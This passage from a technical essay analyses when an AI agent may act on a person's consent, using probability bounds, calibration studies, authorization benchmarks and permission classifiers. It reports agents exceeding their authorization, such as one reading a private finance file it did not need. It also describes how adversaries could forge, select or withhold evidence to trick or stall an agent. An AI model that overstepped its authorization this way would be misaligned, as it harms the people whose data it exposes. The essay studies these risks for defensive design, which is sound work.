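For x = 21 this gives 0.048, the same ceiling as before. In general, L must be at least t/(1 − t) times the prior odds against consent, and the override rate can be at most the reciprocal of that product.

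Ramdas (2018), in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, gives a sharper version that also divides by the average overshoot, which is L's value when it passes the target, divided by the target. This helps the office agent, because each reply changes its credence a lot. Suppose somebody can make it ask the employee again as often as they like, and the errors in the replies are independent. A "yes" multiplies L by 49, and a question that gets no "yes" divides L by 49. The first value past 21 that L can reach is 49, so the ceiling drops to 1/49. If she hasn't consented, a single question gets a "yes" with probability 0.02, and asking forever raises the probability that the agent sends her record only to 1/49, or about 0.0204. If she has consented, the agent will eventually send it.

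Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, derives the same upper bound with a shorter argument, following a 1963 result by the statistician D. Kerridge. If there is no consent, the probability that the evidence stops while the agent's credence in consent is at least t can't exceed the prior odds of consent times (1 − t)/t, whatever the stopping rule. Fowlie contrasts this with p-values, the usual measure in significance testing, which a researcher can make as low as desired by continuing to sample. An adversary who keeps supplying evidence to the office agent may never raise its credence to t.

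The statistician Peter Armitage was suspicious of this indifference to stopping rules. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), he considered a man who deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from his hypothesis, and warned, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." Kerridge's law is a good answer for an agent with two possibilities to consider and a correct prior. Provided the agent has seen all the evidence up to the stopping point, it will be misled no more often than the ceiling allows, even if it doesn't know why the evidence stopped. Armitage's warning applies in full if the adversary can discard a failed attempt and start again.

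Suppose an adversary makes 20 independent attempts, each with a probability of 1/21 of getting a record without consent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{20}{21}\right)^{20} \approx 0.62.$$

If the attempts concern 20 different employees who have all refused, each employee still faces a risk of only 4.8%. But an adversary who will accept anyone's salary record will probably get one.

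If the requests all concern the same employee, and the agent starts afresh each time with a prior of 0.3, the risk that it sends her records without her consent is 62%. Suppose the bank makes the same series of requests for each of the 700 employees who haven't consented. The agent sends the records of about 436 of them, along with those of the 300 who have. Only 41% of the records then go out with consent, although the agent's credence was 0.9 each time. Its prior was wrong because nearly all the repeated requests concerned employees who hadn't consented. If the agent keeps a single running record of the evidence about each employee, including failed attempts, the risk for each employee who hasn't consented falls back under the 4.8% ceiling. Several copies of the agent would have to share that record.

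### Misjudging how the evidence arose

All of these ceilings assume that the agent knows how probable its evidence is with and without consent, which requires knowing how the evidence reached it.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern use an old puzzle to show that the credence a true statement supports can depend on the speaker's habits. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and each pair is equally likely. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully says "b". If a only rules out the case in which b survives, his probability of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But if the jailer picks at random when both b and c are going to die, it stays at 2/3. If the jailer avoids naming b whenever he can, "b" means that c will survive, so a is certain to die.

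Simply ruling out the cases that a statement excludes gives the right answer only if the agent would have been equally likely to hear the statement in every case where it is true. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition does not often hold.

Suppose three colleagues in the office have independent opinions on whether the employee consented, and each is right 80% of the time. The prior is 0.7 and t is 0.9. If the agent hears from one colleague picked at random, a "yes" raises its credence to 0.56/0.62, or 0.903, and it sends the record. Now suppose a go-between hears all three and passes on a "yes" whenever there is one. He reports it accurately, but the agent will hear a "yes" in 99.2% of cases with consent and 48.8% of cases without, so its credence after a "yes" should be about 0.83. If the agent doesn't realize that he is selecting, it will compute 0.903 and override 48.8% of refusals,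 far above the ceiling of 26%.

Grünwald and Halpern's condition fails here because the go-between is sure to pass on a colleague's "yes" if it is the only one, but not if there are others. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways of updating when nobody knows how the information was selected. A cautious office agent could refuse to send the record unless its credence would reach t under every selection method it can't rule out. This is the requirement K(P(c) ≥ t) again, with the go-between's possible habits in place of the agreeable and wary companies.

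Forgery is worse than selection because the evidence needn't contain any truth. Suppose the agent expects to see a "yes" from the employee in 98% of cases with consent and 2% of cases without. With a prior of 0.3, its credence after a "yes" is 0.294/0.308, or about 0.955. The 2% may have been accurate when measured in the company's old mail, but once somebody who wants the records can forge replies, it depends on how often they do.

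| Refusals that produce a "yes" | Agent's credence after a "yes" | Share of "yes" replies with real consent | Records sent without consent, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.955 | 0.955 | 14 |
| 4.7% | 0.955 | 0.90 | 33 |
| 20% | 0.955 | 0.68 | 140 |
| 100% | 0.955 | 0.30 | 700 |

In the last row, the agent follows its rule perfectly and still overrides every refusal. A higher threshold would prevent this only by making the agent ignore genuine replies too, because the agent assigns the same credence to a good forgery as to a real reply.

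An agent that knows how often forgery occurs can allow for it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* adds the possibility of forgery to Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. In its example, a firm reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest. The firm knows the probability that the country's leader chose the report's contents, but can't tell whether this has happened. When that probability is zero, the model reduces to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor model.

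The second row of the table shows the limit for the office agent. If more than about 4.7% of refusals produce a "yes", an agent that knows this has a credence below 0.9 after every "yes" and sends nothing. That protects the 700 employees who haven't consented, but it also stops the agent from acting on the consent of the 300 who have.

The agent's estimate of its own credence is another weak point if a language model produces it. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that tampering with a language model's input can distort the confidence it states. The ceiling applies to probabilities the agent has computed correctly from its evidence, so it doesn't apply to a number somebody else can influence directly.

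### Blocking an agent that requires knowledge

An agent whose knowledge precondition takes forgery into account can't send a record on a forged "yes". But it also never sends a record when every reply might be forged, which helps an adversary who wants the record withheld. Suppose somebody is bidding for the same house as the employee and would benefit if her mortgage application stalled. If the designer's model already includes forgery, the rival bidder doesn't have to do anything. If it doesn't, one convincing demonstration that forgery is possible might be enough to make the designer add it.

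Blocking an agent with a credence threshold of 0.9 is harder, at least through forgery. In the example, the rival would have to persuade the agent that more than 4.7% of refusals produce a "yes". Stopping her reply from arriving, if the rival can do it, is easier. The agent's credence then stays at or below the prior of 0.3, and the agent keeps the record. No ceiling like the one on the override rate limits how often the agent fails to act on real consent, because an adversary who controls the evidence can always withhold it.

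If the designer leaves forgery out of the agent's rule, a forger can fool the agent as easily as they could fool an agent that uses a credence threshold, and the rule gives the agent no reason to look for better evidence.

One compromise is to assume a limit on the number of liars. Kuznets analyses what an agent can learn from a message when its sender may be faulty. If a colleague reports that the employee consented, the agent learns only that the colleague believes this if the colleague is working correctly. Kuznets calls this attitude hope. Hope alone is too weak to act on, so if up to f informants may be faulty, the agent needs the same report from f + 1 informants.

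The reports also have to arrive through separate channels. Kuznets and colleagues point out that a single faulty agent in a chain of messages can fabricate evidence for anything. If confirmations from two coworkers both pass through one mail server, whoever controls the server can invent both, so together they are no stronger evidence than one.

The number of informants determines how easily an adversary can block the agent. Suppose f = 1, so the agent needs two reports. If it has only two informants, a faulty one can stop every disclosure by staying silent. With three, the two honest ones can still get a true report through. In general, the agent needs 2f + 1 informants to be safe against both false reports and silence, and Kuznets mentions this number as a common requirement for tasks in systems with faulty agents. (Some tasks need 3f + 1.)

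The protection fails if the assumed f is too low, so two dishonest colleagues can fool an agent whose designer allowed for one. Still, it is often better to rely on a limit on what adversaries can do than on a measured rate of forgery. The 2% in the office agent's estimate describes how people behaved before they had a reason to forge replies. A forger can change that rate in an afternoon, but usually needs longer to gain control of a second, independent colleague's account.

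## How well current language-model agents judge their own authorization

The calculations so far either took the agent's credence as given or derived it from known rates of genuine and false replies. A language-model agent starts with neither a credence nor those rates. It reads the inbox and writes text, so a threshold rule can't apply until something produces a number to compare with t.

*SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), proposes one such rule, which divides the trust an agent currently deserves by the risk of the proposed action. If the ratio is above a high threshold, the agent acts alone. If it is between that and a lower threshold, the agent asks the user, and below the lower one the system blocks the action. LookOut had much the same three options. Applying the *SoK* rule still requires someone to measure how much trust the agent deserves.

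### Where the number could come from

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is that the employee consented, and use the percentage it writes. This can be done for almost any question. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that the percentage depends on how the prompt is phrased, and that it reflects both how uncertain the model is and how well the model puts that uncertainty into words.

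A designer can also look at the probabilities inside the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it has to answer "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as a credence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two methods. When the model is about to write the first decimal of its confidence, a program reads the probabilities of the ten digits and averages the midpoints of the ranges they stand for, weighted by those probabilities. If 8 and 9 each have a probability of one half, the score is (0.85 + 0.95)/2 = 0.9. The highest possible score is 0.95, so an agent using this method could never meet a threshold of 0.99.

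Another option is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how many answers agree. Ten samples give a credence only to the nearest tenth. Agreement shows how consistently the model answers from its evidence, but not whether that evidence is sound. For example, the answers could all agree that an employee consented because they all rely on the same forged "yes".

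Finally, the designer can leave the decision to a separate classifier, a program that allows or blocks a proposed action based on the evidence. If engineers have measured the classifier's error rates on cases where they know the truth, they can calculate a credence from those rates with the same arithmetic as for the replies in the office agent's inbox.

These methods can give different confidence estimates for the same answer, and so can a single method when the prompt changes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five small open models answer questions from four datasets, then measured each answer's token probability while changing only the text before it. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether stated confidence or token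 probability looked better calibrated. So whoever sets the threshold t also has to fix the exact prompt, since rewording it can have as much effect as moving t.

### How to measure calibration

To check an agent's calibration, a designer needs a set of cases in which somebody has established the truth, together with the agent's number for each. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the cases into M bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of cases in which the agent was right, and averages the gaps:

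$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{cases in bin } m}{\text{all cases}} \times \left|\text{share right} - \text{average confidence}\right|.$$

Suppose the office agent gives 600 replies a 0.99 probability of being genuine, and 540 are. It gives another 400 a probability of 0.7, and 280 are. The gaps between the reported probability and the actual proportion are 0.09 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054. All of the error comes from the 600 replies that an agent with a threshold of 0.99 would act on, although the overall figure looks low.

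An agent can also have a low ECE when its estimates don't distinguish people who consent from people who don't. In the company where 97% of employees agree, an agent that assigns everyone a 97% chance of consent is perfectly calibrated. Two other measures reveal this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 for consent, 0 for none), so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random case with consent gets a higher estimate than a random case without, with ties counting half.

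| Measure | Agent using the base rate | Agent that asks |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.98 |

High thresholds are hard to verify. Expected calibration error (ECE) is usually computed with ten equal bins, which puts all credences from 0.9 to 1 in the same bin, so it can't show whether an agent's credences are accurate enough for a threshold of 0.99 or only for one of 0.92. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of the replies above the threshold are genuine, a designer would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors. For 99.9%, it would take about 3,000.

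### Overconfidence in agents that use tools

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Researchers' measurements mostly concern whether an agent has answered a question or finished a task correctly, which is only indirectly relevant to consent.

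In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of the same model then examined each solution and estimated the probability that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

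Kaddour and colleagues removed most of this overconfidence for GPT by fitting a curve that maps its stated probabilities to observed frequencies, which cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve doesn't change the order of the estimates, and their AUROC was only 0.58. The corrected estimates are close to GPT's average success rate for nearly every task, much like those of the agent that relies on the base rate. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs also helped. For Claude, it cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.24 and raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks the AUROC gain could be chance.

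Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. When all three predicted beforehand whether an attempt would succeed, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

An agent's overconfidence seems to depend on the kind of tool it uses. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how confident a small model was in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, its confidence rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 for a version trained to search the web. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 for a trained version that could run code. They attribute the difference to search returning noisy text, whereas running code gives definite feedback. Reading an inbox is more like searching the web, because a false "yes" in a message doesn't produce an error. Xuan and colleagues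 also rewarded small models during training for accurate confidence, which reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 68%, so training can correct some of the problem.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that good calibration at each step of a long task doesn't guarantee good calibration about the whole task, because errors at different steps are connected. Joint consents raise the same problem. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only how far the agent had got. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence late in the task, which is often when an agent does something irreversible.

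### Predicting and judging permission

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to consent in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with which tools, such as whether a tax service could have their social security number. A language model then predicted decisions it hadn't seen, helped by a program that learned from people with similar preferences.

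The predictions were correct 85.1% of the time. Among those with a confidence of at least 0.91, 94.4% were correct, so confidence roughly matched accuracy. But only 25.9% of requests reached that level, and the assistant would have to ask about the rest.

Across all requests, people had given 92.8% of the permissions the system predicted. It also predicted permission in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused, which would be its override rate if it acted on every prediction. For 37.2% of users, it never wrongly predicted permission, but for one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and hardly at all in others, its predictions were right only 49% of the time.

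A model can judge whether an instruction already covers an action, instead of predicting what the person would choose. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios and four options: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Across five equivalent forms of the same question, how often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points, and how often GPT-OSS-20B did varied by 52.5.

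All ten models chose to ask the user less often when they carried out the task with tools than when they only judged what to do. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Pochampally can't say what caused the drop, because the two situations differed in several ways. The working agent saw no proposed action, for example, and nobody mentioned permission. Still, it is fairly clear that a model which would give a low number when queried may not act on it unprompted, so a threshold rule needs a program that queries the model before every disclosure and stops the agent if the number is below t.

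Three of the models made the right decision in 97% to 100% of cases when they had a written rule to apply, so their difficulty lies in deciding what a vague instruction permits. People find this difficult too. When the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, the models' rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points, while the share of votes for acting among three human annotators fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. Where careful people disagree this much about what the user authorized, there is no settled answer to calibrate a credence against.

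### What agents do under pressure

AuthorizationBench, which Zhang, Li and colleagues presented in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), tests what agents do. Its 286 tasks, set in a simulated environment, are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions. Each task comes with a list of actions that would exceed the instruction. The agent is technically able to take these actions but never needs them to finish the task. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 6,864 runs in total.

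In one task, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was somewhere in the agent's workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

Agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, and was unrelated to how many tasks the agents completed. Because every listed action lacks authorization, the figure is close to an override rate and doesn't depend on how often users consent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overreach. That seems too strong, since they built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each. But the count leaves out any overreach that wasn't on the list.

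More reasoning made almost no difference. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, so agents apparently don't exceed their authorization just because they haven't thought for long enough.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure. The rate was 17.6% under malicious pressure, where planted text tells the agent to overreach or misdescribes what the agent may do, and 23.5% under ordinary pressure. For the office agent, a colleague's message that the bank is waiting might be more dangerous than a crude attempt at manipulation, and a designer who prepares only for forgery will miss that risk.

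Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remains after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area, but consulting may not have caused it. The agents decided when to ask, and they may have asked mainly where the limits were obvious and they would have respected them anyway. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, and real users do so less reliably.

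An agent may not know that its permission has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that models mostly went on to make unauthorized changes when their authority ended without any signal, but did so less often when they received a notice. Better judgment wouldn't have helped the agents that received no notice. If the employee withdraws her consent in a message that never reaches the office agent, the agent's credence that she consents won't change.

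### Reviewers that check each action

Many designs leave the decision to a separate reviewer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends a second model that sees only the user's latest message and judges only whether it explicitly confirms the particular action. A stricter reviewer lets fewer unauthorized actions through but rejects more valid approvals.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers respond to permission at all by presenting the same operation with valid and with invalid authorization, such as a refund before and after somebody revoked the right to issue it. Two of eight reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another let through 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. A reviewer trained to detect harmful content let through 72, which makes sense because a forbidden refund looks as harmless as a permitted one.

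They also used 1,215 requests governed by formal access policies. The best reviewer, Qwen3.5-27B, approved only one of the 448 forbidden requests, an override rate of about 0.2%. Requiring a second reviewer's approval removed that error but also meant rejecting 171 more legitimate requests. These policies state exactly who may do what, which an employee's e-mail rarely does, so the result fits Pochampally's finding that models do well with explicit rules.

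A reviewer can look safe without judging anything if the system blocks an operation whenever the reviewer fails to give a decision. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation, it gave no usable decision in at least 117 of 160 cases, and the system blocked the operation each time. In one such run, the system allowed none of the forbidden operations, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. Forcing the answer into the right format raised the number of permitted operations allowed to 71, and the system still allowed no forbidden ones.

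Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user before it ran most commands. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, based on the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic published the first error rates in March 2026, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing that found a miss rate as high as 81%.

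In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said covered the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't mentioned overwriting the code's history. Similarly, an office agent might take an employee's message "Please help the bank with my mortgage" as consent to send her salary record. A forgery check wouldn't catch this error, because the message is genuine.

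In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the mode's classifier with human reviewers. During programming tasks, each of 1,053 paid testers received one permission prompt whose text had been changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943.

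The company was studying its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The study also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't compare how many harmless ones the testers and the classifier would have blocked. Most of the classifier's earlier misses came from misreading consent, which is harder than recognizing a clearly dangerous command. Still, the 75-point gap is too large for these limitations to fully explain.

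### From error rates to credence

The March error rates are enough to calculate a credence, given an assumption about how many of the agent's actions are unauthorized. Suppose it is 1%. Of 10,000 actions, 9,900 are then authorized and 100 are not. The classifier allows 99.6% of the authorized ones, about 9,860, and 17 of the others. The probability that an allowed action is authorized is therefore

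$$\frac{9860}{9860 + 17} \approx 0.998.$$

An agent with a threshold of 0.99 may rely on this classifier even though it lets through about one in six unauthorized actions. Much of the resulting 0.998 credence comes from assuming a credence of 0.99 before the classifier checks anything.

| Assumed share of unauthorized actions | Credence once the classifier allows an action | Unauthorized actions that pass | Blocked actions that were in fact authorized |
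|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9998 | 17% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.998 | 17% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.981 | 17% | 4% |

The override rate doesn't depend on the assumed share, although the credence does. The classifier is about 5.9 times as likely to allow an authorized action as an unauthorized one (0.996/0.17). On Halpern and Pucella's scale, its permission therefore has a weight of 0.854, well below the 0.98 for a "yes" in the office agent's inbox. A designer who set a minimum weight as well as a credence threshold would want more evidence for anything as sensitive as a salary record.

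The calculation is approximate because it combines rates from two different collections of actions. The 52 overreaching actions are also only those that somebody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher if subtler ones went unnoticed.

### What a click shows

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier account. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine. The experiment with the changed prompt is better evidence of carelessness, since 86.4% of the testers approved a prompt they should have rejected.

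Testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, so an approval click is only weak evidence that a command is acceptable. Even if they approved every acceptable command, a click would be only about 1.16 times (1/0.864) as likely for an acceptable command as for a dangerous one, and would raise a credence of 0.99 to at most 0.9914. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught only about 5% of dangerous commands, down from 17% early in a session, so a click from one of them would raise 0.99 to at most 0.9905.

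This also makes asking less valuable. In the earlier example, the threshold for acting without asking was 0.999, assuming the user's answer was completely reliable. If 86.4% of the people who would object click "approve" anyway, asking prevents only 13.6% of the losses, and the threshold falls to about 0.993. In AuthorizationBench, the agents that consulted their user had a user who read every question.

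On a communicative account of consent, even an unread click could give permission. But hardly anybody still examines an approval button after fifty prompts, so such a button seems to fail Bolinger's burdens condition. If it does, the agent can't claim authorization just because the log contains a click.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of its individual prompts. Plans describe a whole piece of work and interrupt users less often. If the office agent asks the employee one separate question that names her salary record and the bank, her "yes" should be much stronger evidence of consent than her fifty-first click of the day.

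## Rules that combine knowledge and probability

A designer can combine knowledge requirements for consent with probability requirements, as European payment law already does. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a bank that needs strong proof of a payer's agreement to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate a code specific to both. The bank may accept that code only once, and any change to the amount or the payee makes it invalid. But the bank can't be certain who was holding the phone, so for fingerprint readers and similar devices the regulation requires only a "very low probability" of accepting the wrong person.

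### Knowing that a confirmation is on file

The office agent can follow a similar rule, but its designer has to state it carefully. A confirmation event is a recorded act, such as a reply to an exact description of the action, by which a person gives authorization. A forger can create the record without the act, so an agent exposed to forgery can't know that the event took place. It can know what its own files contain. The confirmation rule therefore has two parts:

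- The agent may send the record only if it knows that its files hold a verified, unused confirmation that names this employee, this record and this bank.
- The designer must have good evidence that, when an employee hasn't consented, such a confirmation turns up in at most a fraction e of cases.

The agent easily meets the knowledge requirement, because its files are part of its local state. The requirement is useful because it fixes which evidence counts. A high base rate can't replace the confirmation, and neither can the agent's impression that the employee would be happy to help. The limit on errors then protects people who refuse. Since the agent acts only with a confirmation on file,

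$$P(\text{agent acts} \mid \text{no consent}) \le P(\text{confirmation on file} \mid \text{no consent}) \le e.$$

This is true no matter how many of her colleagues consent. If consent has to be observable, as Bolinger argues, e covers little more than forgery and misfiling, but if consent is an attitude, e must also cover employees who type "yes" without meaning it.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines "this very action" by the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. Each confirmation also carries a budget, the number of times the agent may perform the action. Single-use tokens alone may not enforce this budget. In the paper's example, a person confirms a $500 transfer once. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost, so the agent tries again. If the system records only that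 the old token is spent, it may issue a new one, and the agent transfers another $500 without using any token twice.

Their remedy is a permanent ledger with one entry for each pair of action and confirmation. A repeated request leads back to the same entry, and a retry carries the same reference number, so the receiving system can recognise it as a duplicate. Without the ledger, an office agent might answer the bank's second request for the same file with the employee's old confirmation. Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a confirmation, so their guarantee limits how often the agent uses a confirmation but not the error rate e, which the designer still has to measure.

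### Adding conditions to a threshold

A designer can keep the credence threshold and also require evidence from the person concerned. The agent may then act only if its credence in consent is at least t and it has a positive response to this request that appears to come from the employee. An agent that relies on the base rate fails this test. So does the agent with the Friday deadline, because silence isn't a positive response.

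An employee's past decisions help predict whether she will consent to a new request. The permission assistant that Wu and colleagues built was right 66.9% of the time without any record of a person's own choices, and choices from just one to four earlier requests improved its accuracy by 10.8%. But her history works like a personal base rate, not evidence from her about the new request. If she agreed to nine requests, the record of those nine is the same whether she agrees to the tenth or refuses it.

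Payment law allows this weaker kind of evidence when little money is at stake. The European Commission lets a payment provider skip strong authentication if a payment fits the payer's usual pattern, shows no other warning signs and is small enough for the provider's fraud rate. A provider may do this for card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is at most 0.13%, and up to €500 if the rate is at most 0.01%. The fraud limits apply to the provider's overall results, like Zamir and Moses's probabilistic constraint, while the pattern check adds evidence about the individual. This seems reasonable for limited sums of money, which can be repaid, but disclosing a salary to a bank can't be undone.

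A more direct rule limits both quantities that matter. The agent's credence in consent must be at least t whenever it acts, and its override rate must be at most o:

$$P(\text{consent} \mid \text{local state}) \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{agent acts} \mid \text{no consent}) \le o.$$

With t = 0.99 and o = 0.02, the threshold alone keeps the override rate to at most 2% as long as the prior odds of consent are at most 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, which corresponds to about 66% of employees consenting. Where more employees consent, the override limit is needed to keep the rate that low. The agent that asks gets a "yes" in 98% of cases with consent and 2% of cases without. It meets the override limit in every company, but one "yes" raises its credence to 0.99 only where at least 67% of employees consent. Where fewer consent, the threshold requires it to look for more evidence. The override limit also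 caps what an adversary can achieve when the base rate of consent is so high that the threshold alone gives no protection.

To be 95% confident that the override rate is below 2%, a designer has to test the agent on about 150 refused requests and see no disclosures. Even then, the 2% is an average, and the errors could all fall on a few employees whose mailboxes are easy to break into.

### Stricter rules for acts that nobody can undo

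Another compromise is to require knowledge of consent for irreversible acts and a credence of at least t for reversible ones. The runtime described in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) holds reversible changes in a buffer until it commits them or rolls them back, and sends irreversible calls through a separate approval process. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the software can't restore the previous state on its own.

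Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- The system has a full record of the previous state.
- Whoever acted can put that state back without needing anyone else.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Sending a salary record to a bank fails the last condition, because deleting the message afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure. The agent would therefore need to know that the employee consented, so it would never send the record if forgery were possible. In the running example, this compromise has the same effect as the knowledge precondition. It becomes workable if the designer replaces the knowledge requirement for irreversible acts with the confirmation rule, and keeps the plain threshold for acts like drafting a cover letter.

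Even reversible actions need care. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of a file can erase changes a colleague has made since. They also replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack. A gate based on their classes would have required the user's approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A cruder gate that only distinguished reading from writing would have required it 1,895 times. The finer gate caught more attacks, mainly by treating web access as a way for data to leak, but it didn't reduce the number of approvals.

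### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard that contains no probabilities. They start from the idea in linguistics that a request takes certain things for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. A user may also state a claim outright, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The agent may act only if each claim behind the act is in one of three conditions:

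- Settled: the agent's observations show that the claim is true.
- Resolved: the agent put the claim to the user as an open question, and the user decided it in favour of the act or explicitly authorized the act as it stands.
- Disclosed: the agent told the user about the claim while it was still possible to undo the act.

Let Π be the set of claims behind the act, and σ the set of states that could have produced what the agent has observed. Then

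$$\text{the act is permitted} \iff \text{every } \varphi \in \Pi \text{ satisfies } \sigma \subseteq \varphi, \text{ or is resolved, or is disclosed.}$$

The condition σ ⊆ φ means that φ is true in every state compatible with the agent's observations, so a settled claim is one the agent knows. If a search shows one reservation for Sophia Silva but reports that there are two, the agent can ask which one the user means. If it can reverse a cancellation, it can instead cancel the reservation it sees and immediately tell the user that another one matches. It may not skip both steps just because a second Sophia Silva is unlikely. The standard differs in this way from cost formulas like Horvitz's, which let an agent act without asking when the risk is small enough.

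For the salary record, what matters is whether the employee consents. The agent can't settle this if forgery is possible, and telling her afterwards doesn't help because the disclosure can't be undone, so it has to ask her. The standard then depends on the answer coming from her, and Zhao and colleagues don't study claims about ownership and authority. The office agent would therefore still need a limit on the channel's error rate.

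Their result on indistinguishable worlds, discussed earlier for agents that act partly at random, explains why the standard requires the agent to look or ask. A search tool may return only the first matching reservation, and no other lookup may reveal the second. In that case, the agent is as likely to cancel before asking its first question when two reservations match as when only one does.

They also prove what happens if somebody adds a check, such as a warning in the prompt or a second model that reviews the transcript. Write α₁ and α₂ for the agent's probabilities of acting before its first question in the two worlds, and α₁′ and α₂′ for the same probabilities with the check in place. An agent with a check is still an agent, so the result applies to it too:

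$$\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 \text{ and } \alpha_1' = \alpha_2', \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha_1 - \alpha_1' = \alpha_2 - \alpha_2'.$$

The check prevents right cancellations at the same rate as wrong ones. In the office, a reviewer who reads the same inbox can't filter out perfect forgeries without also filtering out genuine replies. To tell them apart, the agent has to ask or be given a new source of information.

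### What agents did when a second record existed

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier agents from many vendors, along with the newest Claude and GPT models they could get in October 2026. Each agent received 16 versions of requests like the one about Sophia Silva. It could search for and open records, and perform one irreversible action. The table gives the share of runs in which the agents acted.

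| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two, with a note that more may exist | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
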